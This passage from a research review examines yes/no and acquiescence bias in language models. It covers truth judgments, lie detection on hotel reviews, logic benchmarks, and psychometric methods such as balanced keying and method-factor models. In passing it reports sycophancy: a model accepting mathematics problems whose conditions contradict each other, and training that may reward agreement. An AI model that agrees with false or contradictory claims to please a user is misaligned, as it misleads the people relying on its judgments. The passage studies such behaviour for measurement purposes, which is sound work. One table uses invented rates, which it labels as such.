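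An adjustment fitted to each collection worked much better. It used 80% of the questions to find the average gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", then removed that gap from the scores on the other 20%. This nearly eliminated the average bias and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% of its original level. The adjustment relies on knowing that half the right answers are "yes". If most of the statements in a collection were true, it would remove a correct surplus of "yes" along with any bias.

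These results count against the simplest version of the frequency explanation, in which a model has one fixed preference for the more common word. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which a model learns how often "yes" follows particular kinds of question. Testing that would require counting answers in the training text, which Bhatt and Ivanova did not do. Their suggestion that yes-saying in people is mainly social is plausible, but the fact that most models don't show the human pattern is therefore only weak evidence for it.

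Instruction-tuned models were less biased than their base versions in every comparison, by an average of 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to +1. But post-training probably caused the lean toward "no" in moral dilemmas, so its effect on bias seems to depend on the kind of question.

### Calling hotel reviews truthful

Researchers have also asked models whether a writer is being honest. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half deceptive. Each model judged every review with each of three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments. The truth-bias score is the share of reviews that a model called truthful.

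The main comparison used only three pairs of models, each matching a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, with a non-reasoning model from the same company. On average, the reasoning models called 59% of the reviews truthful, and the non-reasoning models 71%. DeepSeek's pair showed the opposite pattern, with its reasoning model R1 calling 79% truthful and its non-reasoning V3 55%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the three pairs, caught only 7% of the deceptive reviews under the most neutral prompt. Reasoning may reduce the tendency to call reviews truthful, but the evidence for a general effect is thin.

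Accuracy can be a misleading measure of lie detection here, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 show. Averaged over the three prompts, GPT-4.1 judged about 57% of the reviews correctly and o3 about 70%. GPT-4.1 labeled 98% of the genuine reviews and 84% of the deceptive ones truthful, which gives a d' of 1.07 and a c of −1.52. o3 labeled 74% and 35% truthful, which gives a d' of 1.03 and a c of −0.14. If the assumptions behind these formulas hold, the two models were about equally good at telling the reviews apart, and the whole gap in accuracy came from GPT-4.1's stronger tendency to label reviews truthful.

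The wording of the prompt could greatly change how readily a model called text truthful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of the reviews truthful when asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, but only 29% when the prompt first mentioned that the text might be deceptive. A single truth-bias score for this model would therefore mean very little.

Barkett and colleagues say that models remain more truth-biased than people. They tested no people, so the comparison relies on earlier research. It also can't hold for every model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 45% over the three prompts, a slight lean toward "deceptive", while people usually lean the other way.

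All three prompts also mentioned the truthful option last. Huang found that some models favour the last option, which would raise the truth-bias score. The task also differs from judging facts because a model can't look up whether a stranger stayed at a hotel and has to go by the style of the review. A model that trusts strangers' reviews might still reject a false statement about chemistry.

### Newer models on questions with right answers

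*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) reports one of the larger tests on recent models. The researchers gave 29 models short premises such as "Savir must be at the party" and asked whether a conclusion was true, for instance that Savir will probably be there. They switched reasoning off wherever they could and read only the first word of each reply. Their bias score is the accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus the accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so it runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

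Of the 29 models, fifteen leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no", though some leaned only very slightly. The models that leaned most strongly were mostly small. Only nine models got at least half the answers right both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was correct.

The scores for larger models are harder to interpret because half the questions contained a negation. One such question gives the premise that Savir might be at the party and asks whether it is *false* that he will probably be there. The benchmark's correct answer is "yes", because "might" does not imply "probably". But "might" doesn't rule out "probably" either, so a careful reader could answer "no" both to "Is it true?" and to "Is it false?" The same problem arose with "approve" and "oppose" in the moral dilemmas.

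The affirmative questions largely avoid this problem. The last column of the table applies the bias formula to them alone.

| Model | Bias on all questions | Bias on affirmative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.13 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.84 | +0.97 |

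Opus 4.7's apparent lean toward "no" disappears, and Gemma 4 12B's reverses. Sonnet 4.6 leans clearly toward "yes", accepting 99% of the valid conclusions but also 35% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.4-mini still leans toward "no". So even fairly recent commercial models don't all lean the same way. The models also answered with reasoning turned off, whereas people using them for hard questions would normally leave it on.

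The test concerns what follows from a premise, whereas *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers plain facts. It put 2,685 false and 895 true statements to GPT-5.5 and six other models in five languages. One prompt was "Is the following statement true?" However, the paper analyzes how clearly the models correct false statements, and does not compare errors on true and false statements in the way needed to estimate a criterion. When a user mentioned a false statement while asking for study materials or academic papers, only 65% of the replies pushed back at all. Failing to object in that setting could reflect politeness or a focus on the request rather than a judgment that the statement is true.

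The phrase "yes-bias" can also mislead, because *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* uses it for sycophancy in mathematics, such as when a model accepts a problem whose conditions contradict each other. GPT-5.2 did this on 36% of the invented problems, but that figure doesn't measure a preference for "yes" over "no".

### What "yes" affirms after a negative question

Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the same negation. When the question was "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 24% of the time. With "not correct" and "not valid" instead, it answered "yes" 85% of the time. For Opus 4.7 the figure rose from 10% to 66%. These increases may not reflect a bias toward "yes", because "Is it not correct that…?" often invites confirmation in English, and "yes" then means that it *is* correct. The benchmark would mark such an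 answer wrong even if the model had understood the premises.

Researchers can find out what a model means by "yes" by letting it finish its sentence. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. In one condition, the model had to begin with "yes" or "no" and continue in a full sentence. The researchers used a fixed rule to classify the opening word, counting "yes" as support for the term in the question ("wrong" in "Wasn't that wrong?"). They used another model to judge what the whole sentence asserted.

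The two readings conflicted in 3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31% of replies to negative questions. The sentences were more reliable than the opening words. They ranked the stories almost exactly as the models' unconstrained answers did, with a median correlation of 0.94. The opening words, read by the fixed rule, had a correlation of 0.67 with the sentences they introduced. Three stronger judges re-read a sample of the conflicting replies to negative questions and agreed with the sentence at least 93% of the time.

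The meaning of "yes" depended on the model and on small differences in the question's wording. In English, after "Don't you think that was wrong?", "yes" meant "it was wrong" in 99% of replies. After "Do you not agree?" and similar questions, "yes" meant "I agree" only 22% of the time and otherwise meant "I do not agree". When asked in Japanese "Do you not oppose it?", Claude Sonnet 5 mostly used "yes" to mean "I oppose it", while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly used it to mean "I do not oppose it".

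In the older experiments, Tjuatja and colleagues used the phrase "wouldn't you agree", which resembles "don't you think", so their English results may be less ambiguous than Braun feared. Braun's own German version, "Stimmst du nicht zu", resembles a group of German questions for which "yes" followed the fixed rule only 59% of the time, with large differences between models. Counting "yes" as agreement would therefore be unreliable for the German version.

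Results were more consistent for plain questions. Huang and colleagues asked about both terms of a pair, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. All 48 combinations of model and language leaned toward "no", by an average of 0.11. This equals −0.22 on the scale in Huang's earlier study, which is twice as large, and corresponds to about 61% "no" over the two opposite questions.

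Neutrality could again explain some of this lean, since an unremarkable act is neither wrong nor especially right. Consistent with this, the lean was stronger for acceptable acts than for clear violations, which are less plausibly neutral.

When the models chose between two full statements labelled with letters, the direction changed. They became slightly more likely to choose the statement that the act was wrong when asked whether it was wrong, and the statement that it was right when asked whether it was right. The effect averaged +0.08, again on the half-size scale, and was positive in every combination of model and language. This is closer to acquiescence than anything in the yes/no answers, because the models favoured the claim in the question. They may also have favoured an option simply because it repeated a word from the question.

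### How the studies compare

The table lists the main results by task, with the age of the models in the last column. "Lean" describes the raw answers, before any attempt to separate a preference for a word from a preference for a verdict.

| Study | Task | Answer format | Lean | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentella and colleagues | Is a sentence grammatical? | Yes/no | "Yes" | Available by 2023 |
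| Tjuatja and colleagues | Survey opinions, leading questions | Letters for yes and no | No consistent direction | Llama 2, GPT-3.5 |
| Braun | Legal texts | Yes/no | Reported as "no" in English; varies by task and baseline | Llama 3, GPT-4o and others |
| Bhatt and Ivanova | General knowledge, short contexts | Probabilities of yes and no | Varies by collection, prompt and family | Open models such as Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 2 |
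| Barkett and colleagues | Is a review honest? | Truthful/deceptive | Mostly "truthful" | GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 and others |
| Hasan and colleagues | Does a conclusion follow? | Yes/no | Split almost evenly | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini, many small models |
| Huang and colleagues | Moral stories, plain questions | Yes/no | "No" in every model and language | Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and others |

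Newer models don't consistently lean more toward "yes" or "no" than older ones. Results are most uniform on the moral stories. On questions with right answers, the direction of the lean varies by task and model, and for Llama 3.1 8B it changed within a single experiment. A model's lean on moral questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will judge factual statements.

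## Balanced keying: pairing statements with their opposites

A high number of "yes" answers is weak evidence of acquiescence bias on its own, because the correct number depends on the questions. Psychologists address this by including statements with opposite meanings in their questionnaires. A scale for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, might contain both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Agreeing with the first statement indicates more neuroticism, so it is a forward-keyed item. Agreeing with the second indicates less, so it is reverse-keyed. If someone agrees strongly with both, their answers reflect a tendency to agree more than their level of neuroticism.

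Balanced keying means using equal numbers of the two kinds of item. The survey with two versions of the pope item relies on the same idea, but each person saw only one version, so the survey could measure the bias only for a whole group. When every respondent answers both kinds, a researcher can estimate the bias of a single person or model.

### Content and bias from two averages

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each answer as a sum:

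x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, and θ is the respondent's position on the trait that the questionnaire is meant to measure. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The bias b is positive for a yea-sayer and negative for a nay-sayer, and ε is random noise.

Over many items the noise averages out. The mean answer to forward items is then F = θ + b, and the mean answer to reverse items is R = 2m − θ + b. Changing the keying flips the sign of θ but not the sign of b, so subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

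θ = m + ½(F − R)

b = ½(F + R) − m

Suppose a respondent on a 1-to-5 scale averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items. The midpoint is 3, so θ = 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and b = (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = +0.8. This respondent is slightly above the middle on the trait and tends strongly to agree.

The same respondent would have scored 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward items. With only reverse items, rescored so that high numbers mean more of the trait, the score would have been 6 − 3.4, or 2.6, which is below the middle of the scale. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias cancels only when p is one half. With one reverse item for every three forward items, this respondent would score 3.8.

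The formulas assume that the reverse items are exact opposites of the forward ones. If people find it easier to agree with "I keep my cool" than with "I worry about things", R will be higher for everyone, and they will all look like yea-sayers. Statistical models that estimate response style as a separate variable can relax this assumption by letting items differ.

The bias b is also broader than acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues define it as a pull toward one end of the scale, or toward one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. A model biased toward the number 5 or the last option in a list would get the same b as a model that accepts statements too readily. Balanced keying separates the effect of content from everything else that pushes answers in one direction, without distinguishing among those other influences.

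### Fifty-six models on a personality inventory

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 post-trained models to measure how much of the difference between models reflects bias. They compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The inventory measures five broad traits, and 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They gave each model every item in a new conversation, using the same wording that people had seen, and required a number as the reply.

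The main test correlates F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, those with a high F will also have a high R, and the correlation will be positive. The covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so the sign of the correlation shows which is larger.

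| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without those that always gave the same answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The signs of the correlations are opposite on every trait. Five models, most of them small, gave the same number to all 300 items, which is the most extreme form of response bias. Removing these models weakens the correlations a little but changes none of the signs.

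If each mean covers enough items to make the noise negligible, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. For neuroticism, this share is 84% in models and 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they do not mean that bias determines 81–90% of a model's answer. They could be high partly because the models have similar traits, which would leave little other variation to explain. This kind of correlation also can't detect a bias that every model shares. If all 56 models added half a point to every answer, every F and every R would rise by the same amount and the correlation would not change.

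The estimates of b for individual models fall on both sides of zero, meaning some models lean toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing. The large bias share therefore does not reflect a common tendency to say yes. This fits the near-even split that Hasan and colleagues found on logical questions.

Meyer and colleagues take the two-sided pattern as evidence against sycophancy as the cause, since training that rewards agreement should push models in one direction. This counts against sycophancy as a general explanation, but some of the yea-saying models may still have learned to agree in post-training, and the study included no base models for comparison.

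More capable models were somewhat less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had slightly smaller biases, but the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open-weight models. Their typical bias was as large as people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large as people's on openness and extraversion. These ten models date from spring 2026 and are too few to show much about proprietary models in general.

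### Why biased answers look reliable

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items give consistent results. They usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. A strong bias can also produce this consistency.

After the researcher rescores the reverse-keyed items, the covariance between two items with the same keying is the trait variance plus the bias variance. For two items with opposite keying, it is the trait variance minus the bias variance, because rescoring flips the bias in one of them. On an all-forward scale, every pair has the same keying, so bias raises alpha as if it were consistency. On a balanced scale, the bias mostly cancels, but it can push alpha below zero because slightly more than half the pairs have opposite keying. On a four-item scale, for example, each item is paired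 with two items of opposite keying and only one of the same keying.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments: the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had also completed. Some of the risk measures were questionnaires, and others were choices between gambles. For the gambles, the equivalent of balanced keying is to label the risky gamble A in some problems and B in others.

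The larger an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items, the less reliable it appeared when models answered it, with a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52. For people, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and reliability was only −0.41, and their answers to balanced instruments were still clearly consistent.

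The pattern held under ten ways of asking the questions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. Some of the ten reversed the order of the answer options for every item. The results don't show whether models favour agreement, a high number or a position in the list, because any of the three would make reliability depend on keying. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on only half the items, which might separate bias from content without rewriting the items, but they did not try it.

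The same problem affects truth judgments. A model that calls most affirmative statements "true" will give similar answers across topics and repeated tests. That consistency could come from firm views about the facts or from a low criterion for answering "true", and only statements for which these two explanations predict different answers can distinguish them.

A model's answers can have a large directional bias and still depend on the particular item. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, producing 74.9 million ratings in total.

  

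They then split each rating into four parts: the rating of the word shared by all the models, the model's general tendency to rate high or low on that scale, the model's own deviation on that word, and noise. The shared rating accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and the model's deviation on individual words for 16.9%. This method relies on a very large number of items instead of reversed ones, so the general tendency remains ambiguous. A model that rates nearly every word as highly moral may be biased toward high numbers, or it may judge most words to be highly moral.

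### Misreading instead of agreeing

The main objection to these estimates is that a respondent can agree with both a statement and its opposite because they misread one of them. Someone who skims "I keep my cool" and takes it for another question about worrying will answer it in the wrong direction, and the formulas will count the mistake as bias.

Suppose a respondent has no bias but treats a share q of the reverse items as if they were forward items. The mean R then becomes 2m − θ + 2q(θ − m), and the estimated bias is q(θ − m) when it should be zero. The earlier respondent's means of 4.2 and 3.4 could have come from a true θ of 4.2, no bias, and a misreading of two thirds of the reverse items. The formulas would still estimate θ as 3.4 and the bias as +0.8, when the true values are 4.2 and zero.

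Misreading is detectable because the error it causes depends on the trait. Respondents who misread items will look like yea-sayers if they are high on the trait and nay-sayers if they are low, whereas acquiescence pushes both groups' answers toward agreement.

Misreading would also have to be very common to explain the personality results by itself. If every model misread the same share of reverse items, that share would have to be more than half for F and R to be positively correlated. Very small models might misread that many, but it is hard to believe that Claude or GPT-5.4 would.

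Reverse-keyed items often contain negation, which language models handle unreliably. To check whether this affected their results, Meyer and colleagues recalculated the correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08. They also found that a model's bias tended to stay similar in direction and size throughout the personality inventory. If models describe themselves as high on some traits and low on others, misreading the reverse-keyed items should have made the direction vary.

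A statement can also be reversed without negation, as in "I keep my cool," and a model could misread such an item for other reasons. The check shows that negation did not cause the result, but it does not rule out a more general difficulty with reversed items.

### Agreement among synthetic survey respondents

An October 2026 audit makes that difficulty look more serious. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested whether models could stand in for human survey respondents. Each model received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and position, and had to answer 68 workplace questions as each employee would. Thirteen of the questions, all about attitudes to change, were reverse-keyed. The audit covered 47 ordinary generative models and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each point on the scale instead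 of text.

They measure agreement with the balanced index, which estimates b on a scale from 0 to 1 as the average of the forward and reverse means, minus 0.5. They report how far each model is from the human sample in standard deviations of the human index.

This index replaced a faulty one from *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier audit of 37 generative models on the same survey, in which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured acquiescence as F − R. In the formulas above, F − R equals 2(θ − m), so it measures content and leaves out the bias. A respondent who agrees with everything would therefore score zero for acquiescence.

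A data error made the problem worse. The file stored people's answers to reverse-keyed items after rescoring, but it stored the models' answers as given. On "I usually resist new ideas", GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, close to the human average of 1.86. Rescoring changed the human average to 4.14, so the comparison showed a gap of more than two points.

The first version of the earlier audit reported that models agreed more than people by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. With the balanced index, the October audit found a median shift of only 0.21 across its 47 generative models. For GPT-5.4-mini, the shift fell from +1.29 to +0.21. The apparent strong and almost universal tendency to agree was mostly a measurement error.

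The October audit also splits the index into its two halves, forward and reverse items. A model that simply agrees more than people do should score higher than they do on both.

| Model | Overall shift | Forward items | Reverse items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | +3.41 | +3.68 |
| Jev 1.13 | +1.01 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | +1.48 | +0.78 | +2.18 |
| Kev 4B | +1.57 | +0.18 | +2.95 |
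| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 |
| Median of 47 generative models | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 |

Only four of the 14 decision models, including Solar Decide Flash and Jev, agreed clearly more than people on both kinds of item. For seven others, most or nearly all of the shift came from the reverse-keyed items, and the remaining three had small shifts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that misreading fits the pattern in those seven better than a general tendency to agree does. Their clearest example is Microsoft-Decision-1, which averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", two points above the human mean. That statement contains no negation in English, so a check like the one on the personality inventory would not have excluded it.

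The split is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't account for models that avoid strong answers. The median generative model chose the midpoint 38% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and the ends of the scale 3% of the time, compared with 27% for people. People in this sample mostly agreed with the forward items and disagreed with the reverse ones. A model that tends toward the middle will therefore agree less than people with forward items and more with reverse items, even if it interprets every item correctly. The last row of the table shows this pattern.

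A tendency to agree, added to this drift, would raise both numbers. For Kev 4B, an upward push of 1.57 on all items and a drift of about 1.39 toward the middle would give its +0.18 and +2.95. Kev 4B chose the midpoint 43% of the time and almost never used the ends of the scale, so this combination is a realistic alternative explanation to misreading.

Mild agreement with every item could explain Microsoft-Decision-1's score of 3.86, but drift can't, because the score is on the far side of the midpoint. The model's forward and reverse means differed by only 0.21 points, compared with 2.00 in people, and a model that answered "somewhat agree" to every item would produce similar results.

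Simulated employees who dislike change would provide a better test. When playing one, a model that misreads reverse items would disagree with both kinds of item, while a model biased toward agreement would still agree too much with both. The audit does not report results separately for these employees.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because they asked different questions. Meyer and colleagues asked why models differ from one another when answering as themselves, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked how far models playing a particular person depart from the population that person belongs to. How a model receives the questions also matters. GPT-6 Luna's shift was +0.53 when it wrote its answers as text and +1.48 when it was used as a decision model, but the prompts also differed, and the two services may not run identical models.

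### Crossing truth with polarity

Factual statements such as "Paris is not in France" make it easier to tell misreading from acquiescence because the correct answer is known. No one can say what a model should answer to "I keep my cool". A set of factual statements can also include false ones, which serve the same purpose as the employees who dislike change.

The biases measured with personality items probably differ in size from those in truth judgments. A model may have no experience of the parties and moods that personality items describe, so habits of answering can strongly influence its responses. It has a much stronger reason to choose one answer when judging a claim about a well-known fact. Researchers can still use the balanced design for truth judgments, but they need both true and false claims, each in an affirmative and a negated version.

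The table gives invented rates at which two models answer "true" to the four resulting kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | Paris is in France | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Affirmative, false | Paris is in Japan | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Negated, true | Paris is not in Japan | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Negated, false | Paris is not in France | 0.25 | 0.30 |
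| Average of affirmative statements | | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Average of all four | | 0.525 | 0.625 |

With equal numbers of each kind, half the statements are true, so an unbiased model should answer "true" half the time. On affirmative statements alone, both models answer "true" 62.5% of the time and appear equally biased. When the negated statements are included, Model B still answers "true" too often, but Model A's overall rate falls to 52.5%, barely above half.

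Pairing each claim with its negation helps distinguish acquiescence from errors in handling negation. Model A answers "true" to the claim that Paris is in France at a rate of 0.95 and to its negation at 0.25. These rates average 0.60, which is 0.10 above the neutral point. For the claim that Paris is in Japan, the rates are 0.30 and 0.60, which average 0.45, or 0.05 below neutral. Model A's apparent bias changes sign with the truth of the claim, as it would if the model sometimes ignored the "not". Model B averages 0.625 on both pairs, so its excess is the same whether the claim is true or false, as acquiescence predicts.

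The criterion follows a similar pattern. Model A's c is −0.56 on affirmative statements, a clear lean toward "true", and +0.21 on negated ones, a lean toward "false". Combining the hit rates and false-alarm rates from both sets gives a c of −0.08. Model A is also much worse at telling true from false when a statement contains "not", with a sensitivity (d') of 0.93 on negated statements compared with 2.17 on affirmative ones. Model B has a c of −0.56 and a d' of 2.17 on both types.

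Model A's overall lean is small, but its affirmative answers are still not safe to trust. It accepts 30% of false affirmative statements, and people ask about affirmative statements most often. This tendency disappears when the statement is negative, so the small overall lean shows only that the model does not tend to accept statements regardless of content.

Two opposite biases could also cancel out if Model A called statements "true" too often in general but too rarely when they contained "not". To check for this, a researcher could reverse some statements without negation, using "6 is odd" as well as "6 is not even". If the surplus of "true" answers appeared with "odd" but not with "not even", the second bias would come from the word "not". In the 1961 experiment, people also made far more errors on number statements containing "not". Negation changes how true and false statements are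 arranged in a model's activations, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may misclassify negated ones.

The two versions must also be exact opposites, like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so that one must be true and the other false. Many of the negated questions used by Hasan and colleagues were not exact opposites of the originals, so a careful reader could say "no" to both.

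Even a balanced set can't show why Model B answers "true" so often, because "true" means acceptance in all four rows of the table. Model B might be biased towards the word itself or towards whichever option the prompt lists first. Huang's method for moral dilemmas addresses this by replacing the answer words with letters, then balancing which letter stands for which answer and which option comes first. Each of the four kinds of statement then needs four prompts, making sixteen in all. If Model B still chose the letter for "true" too often, and did so equally for true and false claims, the surplus would be verdict attachment.

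## Method-factor models: estimating response style as a separate variable

Balanced keying gives a simple estimate of each respondent's bias, but it treats all items as equally good measures of the trait. It also can't show whether the bias is one consistent tendency or an average of unrelated quirks. To address both problems, psychologists fit a statistical model that includes response style as a separate variable.

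These models are a form of factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many answers with a few unobserved variables called factors. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to say they like parties, and a factor for extraversion would account for both answers. An item's loading on a factor is how much the answer changes when the factor rises by one unit. Exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings, while in confirmatory factor analysis the researcher fixes some in advance, usually at zero, and checks how well the restricted model reproduces the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and by convention acceptable from 0.95.

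A method factor is a factor for the way respondents answer, as opposed to what the items ask about. With one content factor and one method factor for response style, the answer of respondent i to item j is

x_ij = μ_j + k_j λ_j θ_i + b_i + ε_ij

Here μ_j is the average answer to the item, θ_i is the respondent's position on the trait, λ_j is the item's loading on that trait, and k_j is the keying, +1 or −1 as before. The style b_i has a loading of 1 on every item, so it shifts all of a respondent's answers in the same direction by the same amount.

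The idea that method contributes to scores goes back to Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. If honesty and sociability correlate when people rate themselves, but not when friends rate one of the two traits, the correlation probably comes from self-rating. Campbell and Fiske judged these tables by eye and did not estimate a response style for each respondent.

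Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman (2006) described a simple way to estimate response style as a separate variable in *Random Intercept Item Factor Analysis*. Ordinary factor analysis gives each item j one intercept, μ_j, which is the same for everyone. They let the intercept vary between people by adding a term b_i for each person i. This adds only one parameter, the variance of b, and standard software can fit the model.

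### Why the model needs both keyings

Suppose that all the content loadings are 1 and that content and style are unrelated. With a content variance of 0.2 and a style variance of 0.8, two items with the same keying have a covariance of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the items have opposite keying, the content part changes sign, so their covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A researcher can calculate both variances from these two values. Half their sum is the style variance, 0.8, and half their difference is the content variance, 0.2.

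| Content variance | Style variance | Covariance, same keying | Covariance, opposite keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

A questionnaire with only forward items provides only the third column, which is the same in every row, so its data fit a strong trait with little bias exactly as well as a strong bias with little trait. If the items have different content loadings, assuming that style affects every item equally can in principle separate the two, but the result then depends entirely on that assumption.

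### Fits to language models

An early attempt to fit such a model to language models failed. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item personality inventory. Each language model answered as 100 personas (short descriptions of fictional people). The inventory divides each trait into three sub-scales, and a factor model with three sub-scale factors had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.90 for people and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the language models. Adding an acquiescence factor brings the fit for people to an acceptable level or close to it. For the language models, the software found no solution under any prompt set-up.

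This failure doesn't show that the models lacked a response style. Some items had no variation, and 100 personas is a small sample for so many unknowns. The code that Sühr and colleagues print also differs from the random-intercept model by giving each item its own loading on the extra factor. It sets the correlations between the three sub-scales to zero, so the extra factor has to absorb whatever they share, which for extraversion includes the trait itself. Even if the software had found a solution, the factor might have measured the trait rather than response style.

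Later studies have mostly fitted content factors, with poor results. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), a confirmatory analysis of a 60-item inventory gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) tested two standard factor structures for a questionnaire on how students manage their own learning, and found CFIs between 0.71 and 0.83 across five language models. A review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), reports that factor models derived from people fit language models badly. Leaving out a strong response style would cause poor fit, but so would many other things. The inventory in *Cognitive phantoms* reached a CFI of only 0.75 even with people.

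Poor fit might also mean that human traits are the wrong thing to measure in language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 rating-scale items, about half of them reverse-keyed, on things language models do, such as adding disclaimers. A standard test suggested 19 factors, which Contreras attributed largely to small method effects. The five factors in the final solution describe content, such as verbosity and caution. They reappeared in a second set of runs, but the overall fit was still poor, with a CFI of 0.65 even when items could load on several factors. The five scales had high internal consistency, but four of them barely predicted how human raters judged the models' behaviour, so a factor can be stable without measuring what its name suggests.

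### Item response models and the criterion

Item response theory does for right and wrong answers roughly what factor analysis does for ratings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits three common versions to language models' benchmark results. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ_i and each item an easiness β_j, and sets the probability of a correct answer to σ(θ_i + β_j), where σ is the logistic function. The most complex adds a guessing parameter for each item, but this parameter is the same for every language model, so it can't represent one model having a stronger tendency than another to answer "true".

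Scoring answers as correct or incorrect also hides acquiescence. A model that leans toward "true" does better on true statements and worse on false ones, so its ability score may hardly change. The remedy is to predict the answer "true" instead of the correct answer:

P("true") = σ(t_j(θ_i + β_j) + b_i)

Here t_j is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, so truth has the same role as keying in a personality questionnaire. A model with θ + β = 1 and b = 0.5 labels 82% of true statements and 38% of false ones "true", for an accuracy of 72%. Without the bias (b = 0), the rates would be 73% and 27%, and the accuracy would be 73%.

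This is signal detection theory in another form, with a logistic curve in place of the normal curve used in the earlier formulas. For items of the same easiness, θ + β corresponds to half the sensitivity d', and b corresponds to the criterion c with its sign reversed. A method-factor model also assumes that each language model's b is the same for every item, which researchers can test.

Other item response studies of language models have measured different things. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fits a five-trait model to answers on a seven-point scale to measure a preference for flattering answers. This preference depends on the item's content, since a respondent who wants to look good agrees with "I am reliable" and disagrees with "I am lazy". It is therefore different from acquiescence, and a balanced questionnaire won't necessarily remove it.

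### Who counts as a respondent

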